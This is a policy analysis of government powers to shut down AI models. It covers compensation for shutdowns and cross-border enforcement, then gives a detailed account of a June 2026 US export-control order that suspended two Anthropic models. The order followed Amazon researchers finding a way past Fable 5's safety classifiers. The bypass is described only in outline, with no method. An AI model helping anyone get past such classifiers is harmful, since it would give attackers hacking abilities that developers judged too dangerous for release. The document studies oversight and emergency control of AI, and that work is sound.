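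If the government compensated everyone for every shutdown, officials with a limited budget would hesitate to order one, and developers would have less reason to prevent faults. As a reasonable compromise, the government could compensate the company and its customers if a court found that the official had no adequate basis for the order when giving it. Otherwise, the developer would remain liable to customers for faults it could have prevented. Hospitals can't wait for a judgment before paying clerks to answer the telephone, so an authority that stops a critical service may also need a small emergency fund.

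### When the model runs in another country

Suppose the hospital is in Britain, the machines are in Ireland and the developer is in California. British officials can deal with the hospital, and perhaps with local branches of the other two companies, but they can't force the machines in Ireland to shut down. The European Commission can restrict the model on the EU market, but it is less clear that this would stop the Irish machines from answering a British hospital, which is outside that market. Under the Kill Switch Act, the US government could order the developer to stop serving the model everywhere.

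A country where an AI model is harming people may be unable to stop it, while the developer's home government can stop it for countries that had no say. California's proposal would give a single state the same power. According to the State of California, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, so an order meant to protect Californians could shut down scheduling in a British hospital. The Kill Switch Act requires a company to notify users as far as practicable, but it doesn't require anyone to warn foreign governments.

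Information is also hard to share across borders. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models prevents companies from sharing those models with other governments. If it does, a foreign authority would have to decide whether to block a model it hasn't been able to test.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, would give governments a little more information. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the US government, China, Google or Meta. A French official might therefore get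 a warning directly from an American company. But the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and does not oblige anyone to stop a model at another country's request.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, where most frontier development happens, and an agreement without them would be of limited use in an emergency. Reaching one through the G20 is difficult because the group works by consensus and the American government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements with its own companies.

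Even a successful compact on those subjects would not make a shutdown order valid abroad. It might get a British official a prompt answer from Washington about what had gone wrong, but getting the model stopped would require a separate agreement. Each country would have to promise to consider the other's request within, say, 24 hours, and name an office able to act on it. Britain would also need a legal power to stop models at the other country's request, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. If an American or Irish authority asked Britain next year to stop a model running on British machines, British officials might therefore have to rely on the company's goodwill.

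## The June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two leading AI models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without using any law written for AI. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone worldwide. This is the closest thing so far to a test of a government shutdown, though nobody planned it as one.

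Anthropic had released the models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. Anyone who got past the classifiers might therefore be able to use abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

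### From a phone call to a worldwide suspension

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to raise it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

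| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| June 11 | Amazon tells officials about the bypass | 2 days after release |
| June 12, 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | About a day |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order | 4 hours 21 minutes |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice of the suspension | 3 hours 29 minutes |
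| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon's cloud service posts its own notice | 36 minutes |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | About half an hour |
| June 26 | A second letter lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| June 30 | The Commerce Department withdraws the order | 4 days |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide | 1 day |

The times of the two notices come from copies in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Among the resellers, Amazon quickly revoked access in all regions, and GitHub suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant the same day (GitHub, 2026).

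Carrying out the order took about four hours and 40 minutes. The technical work may have taken much less time, since Anthropic's executives were also arguing with officials that day. The full time is short for a dispute about safeguards but long for an attack in progress. The 2,000 faulty agents in the earlier example would take about 2.8 million actions in that time.

### An export without a shipment

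The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, covers items that someone might divert to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The licence requirement had no end date, and violating it could bring criminal and civil penalties.

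Lawyers questioned both grounds. Customers use Fable 5 remotely and never receive its weights, and Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat such remote use of software as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought the department had none. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including citizens of close allies.

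The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that a stretch, because the regulations don't count mere potential access to a technology as a release of it, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Some answers, such as information needed for a cyberattack, might themselves count as controlled technology, but that would support blocking those answers much better than blocking all use of the model. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, a week before the department withdrew the order.

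### What officials told Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Bloomberg also saw the letter and reported in News Times (2026) that it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. But according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report on the same letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. These accounts are consistent if Lutnick named the danger that the regulation covers without giving facts to show that these models posed it.

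The two sides disagree more sharply about the phone calls. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused (Tom's Hardware). People close to Anthropic say that on the first call the government only demanded that the company take the models down, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports a dispute about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. Anthropic's side denies it and says its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. A written request to a pre-agreed emergency contact would have prevented most of this argument.

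### Was the order proportionate?

The government's security case is that the classifiers were the main barrier between the public and a powerful hacking tool. Sacks said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". If Amazon could find the bypass within two days of release, hostile intelligence services might too, and officials could not reasonably wait for an attack before acting.

Officials also had older reasons to distrust Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organisations to the 111 that the government had approved for an earlier Mythos model. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

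Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow bypass. It argued that no developer can make a model immune to every bypass, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and shown how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all succeeded. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

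Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers little they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence about what the bypass could have produced on harder tasks, which an official would have needed to know that Friday. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, as Perez notes. On the public evidence, a pause of a few days to test the bypass seems defensible, but a worldwide suspension of almost three weeks does not.

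The order received little review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said the testing centre handles such assessments. If the centre assessed the bypass after Amazon's call, it had about a day. Kessler also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter, because the rules don't require it. One department therefore judged the risk, chose the remedy and decided when to end it. The Pentagon was already fighting Anthropic in court, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment.

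Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting a scale for judging such bypasses. It would score how much a bypass adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A scale like this would have given both sides something specific to test on June 12, although an authority shouldn't leave the scoring to the developer.

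### Why everyone lost access

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Forrester's *Total Recall* explains that Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship of its subscribers and employees, and to have proof that resellers and customers were also keeping foreigners out.

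Even a good nationality check might not have satisfied the company's lawyers. If a model had 200 million users, half of them foreign nationals, a check that caught 99% of the foreign nationals would still miss one million, and each could count as a violation.

Anthropic could already restrict parts of its service, but not by nationality. Its classifiers could block certain kinds of request, and it could withdraw one model while leaving others running. A narrower order might have required Anthropic to make Fable 5 refuse more security requests for a few days. It could also have let vetted American users keep Mythos 5, since their version already had fewer safeguards and they didn't need a bypass. The government might still have wanted to suspend some foreign partners, and Anthropic could have done that by name.

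The second letter took roughly that approach. It lifted the Mythos 5 restrictions for organisations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This was practical because Anthropic knew who those customers were. Before an emergency, an authority should ask each developer which products, kinds of request, organisations and countries it can cut off separately, and word its orders to match. IAPP suggests that the order singled out foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. If so, a better-designed power could have avoided much of the disruption.

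### Customers and allies

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that businesses that had built the models into their work stopped in the middle of tasks, usually with no remedy under their contracts. Anthropic's other models kept running. If the hospital's scheduling agent had used Fable 5, staff could have moved it to Claude Opus 4.8 that night, provided someone had already tested it on that model. Luckily for customers, Fable 5 was only three days old, so few could have come to depend on it.

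Allied governments had to negotiate with Washington for access to a private company's product. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". The article lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among those cut off, although it also says the agency was still discussing access days earlier. The suspension took a defensive tool away from organisations that were using it to find flaws in their own systems.

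Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to America's control of GPS. Europe, Russia and China built their own satellite systems because Washington might deny them the signal. Allies that fear another suspension have a similar reason to prefer open-weight models. Each use of a shutdown power may therefore move some users to systems the government can't shut down.

Other developers noticed the order. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. The government's process for reviewing new models is voluntary only in a limited sense. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it.

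### Switching the models back on

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, but by the next day the talks had reached an impasse. The eventual fix was a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. A persistent attacker might still get past it, but Anthropic says whatever gets through isn't detailed enough to help. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

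The conditions for lifting the order went well beyond this fix. Lutnick wrote in the June 30 letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, report malicious activity, and look for and address security risks (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, techpartner.news). He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised government testers earlier access to some new models and their safeguards, as well as staff and computing power for joint research. Much of this is sensible, but Anthropic was in a poor position to refuse while its best product was off the market.

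Perez points out that the models returned in stages and on the basis of evidence, which most legal provisions for stopping AI neglect. The staging worked well, with vetted organisations regaining access first and the public five days later. The evidence was harder to follow, because nobody published the standard Anthropic had to meet. Lutnick explained publicly that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune (2026)).

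The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from both models for the first two weeks, while the company worked on the repair. Any shutdown order should exempt the people who have to fix the system.

### Why this was the easy case

Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same night. It is an American company, so the threatened penalties were a real risk. It ran the models itself or through a few large resellers that cooperated, and customers had no copies of the weights. The models weren't attacking anyone or resisting shutdown. Officials didn't ask Anthropic to delete the weights or stop its American staff from using the models, so the episode didn't test those harder steps.

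Kimi K2.7, one of the eight models that matched Fable 5's exploit demonstration, came from a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. The Commerce Department could have sent that developer the same letter, but every copy people had already downloaded would have kept working.
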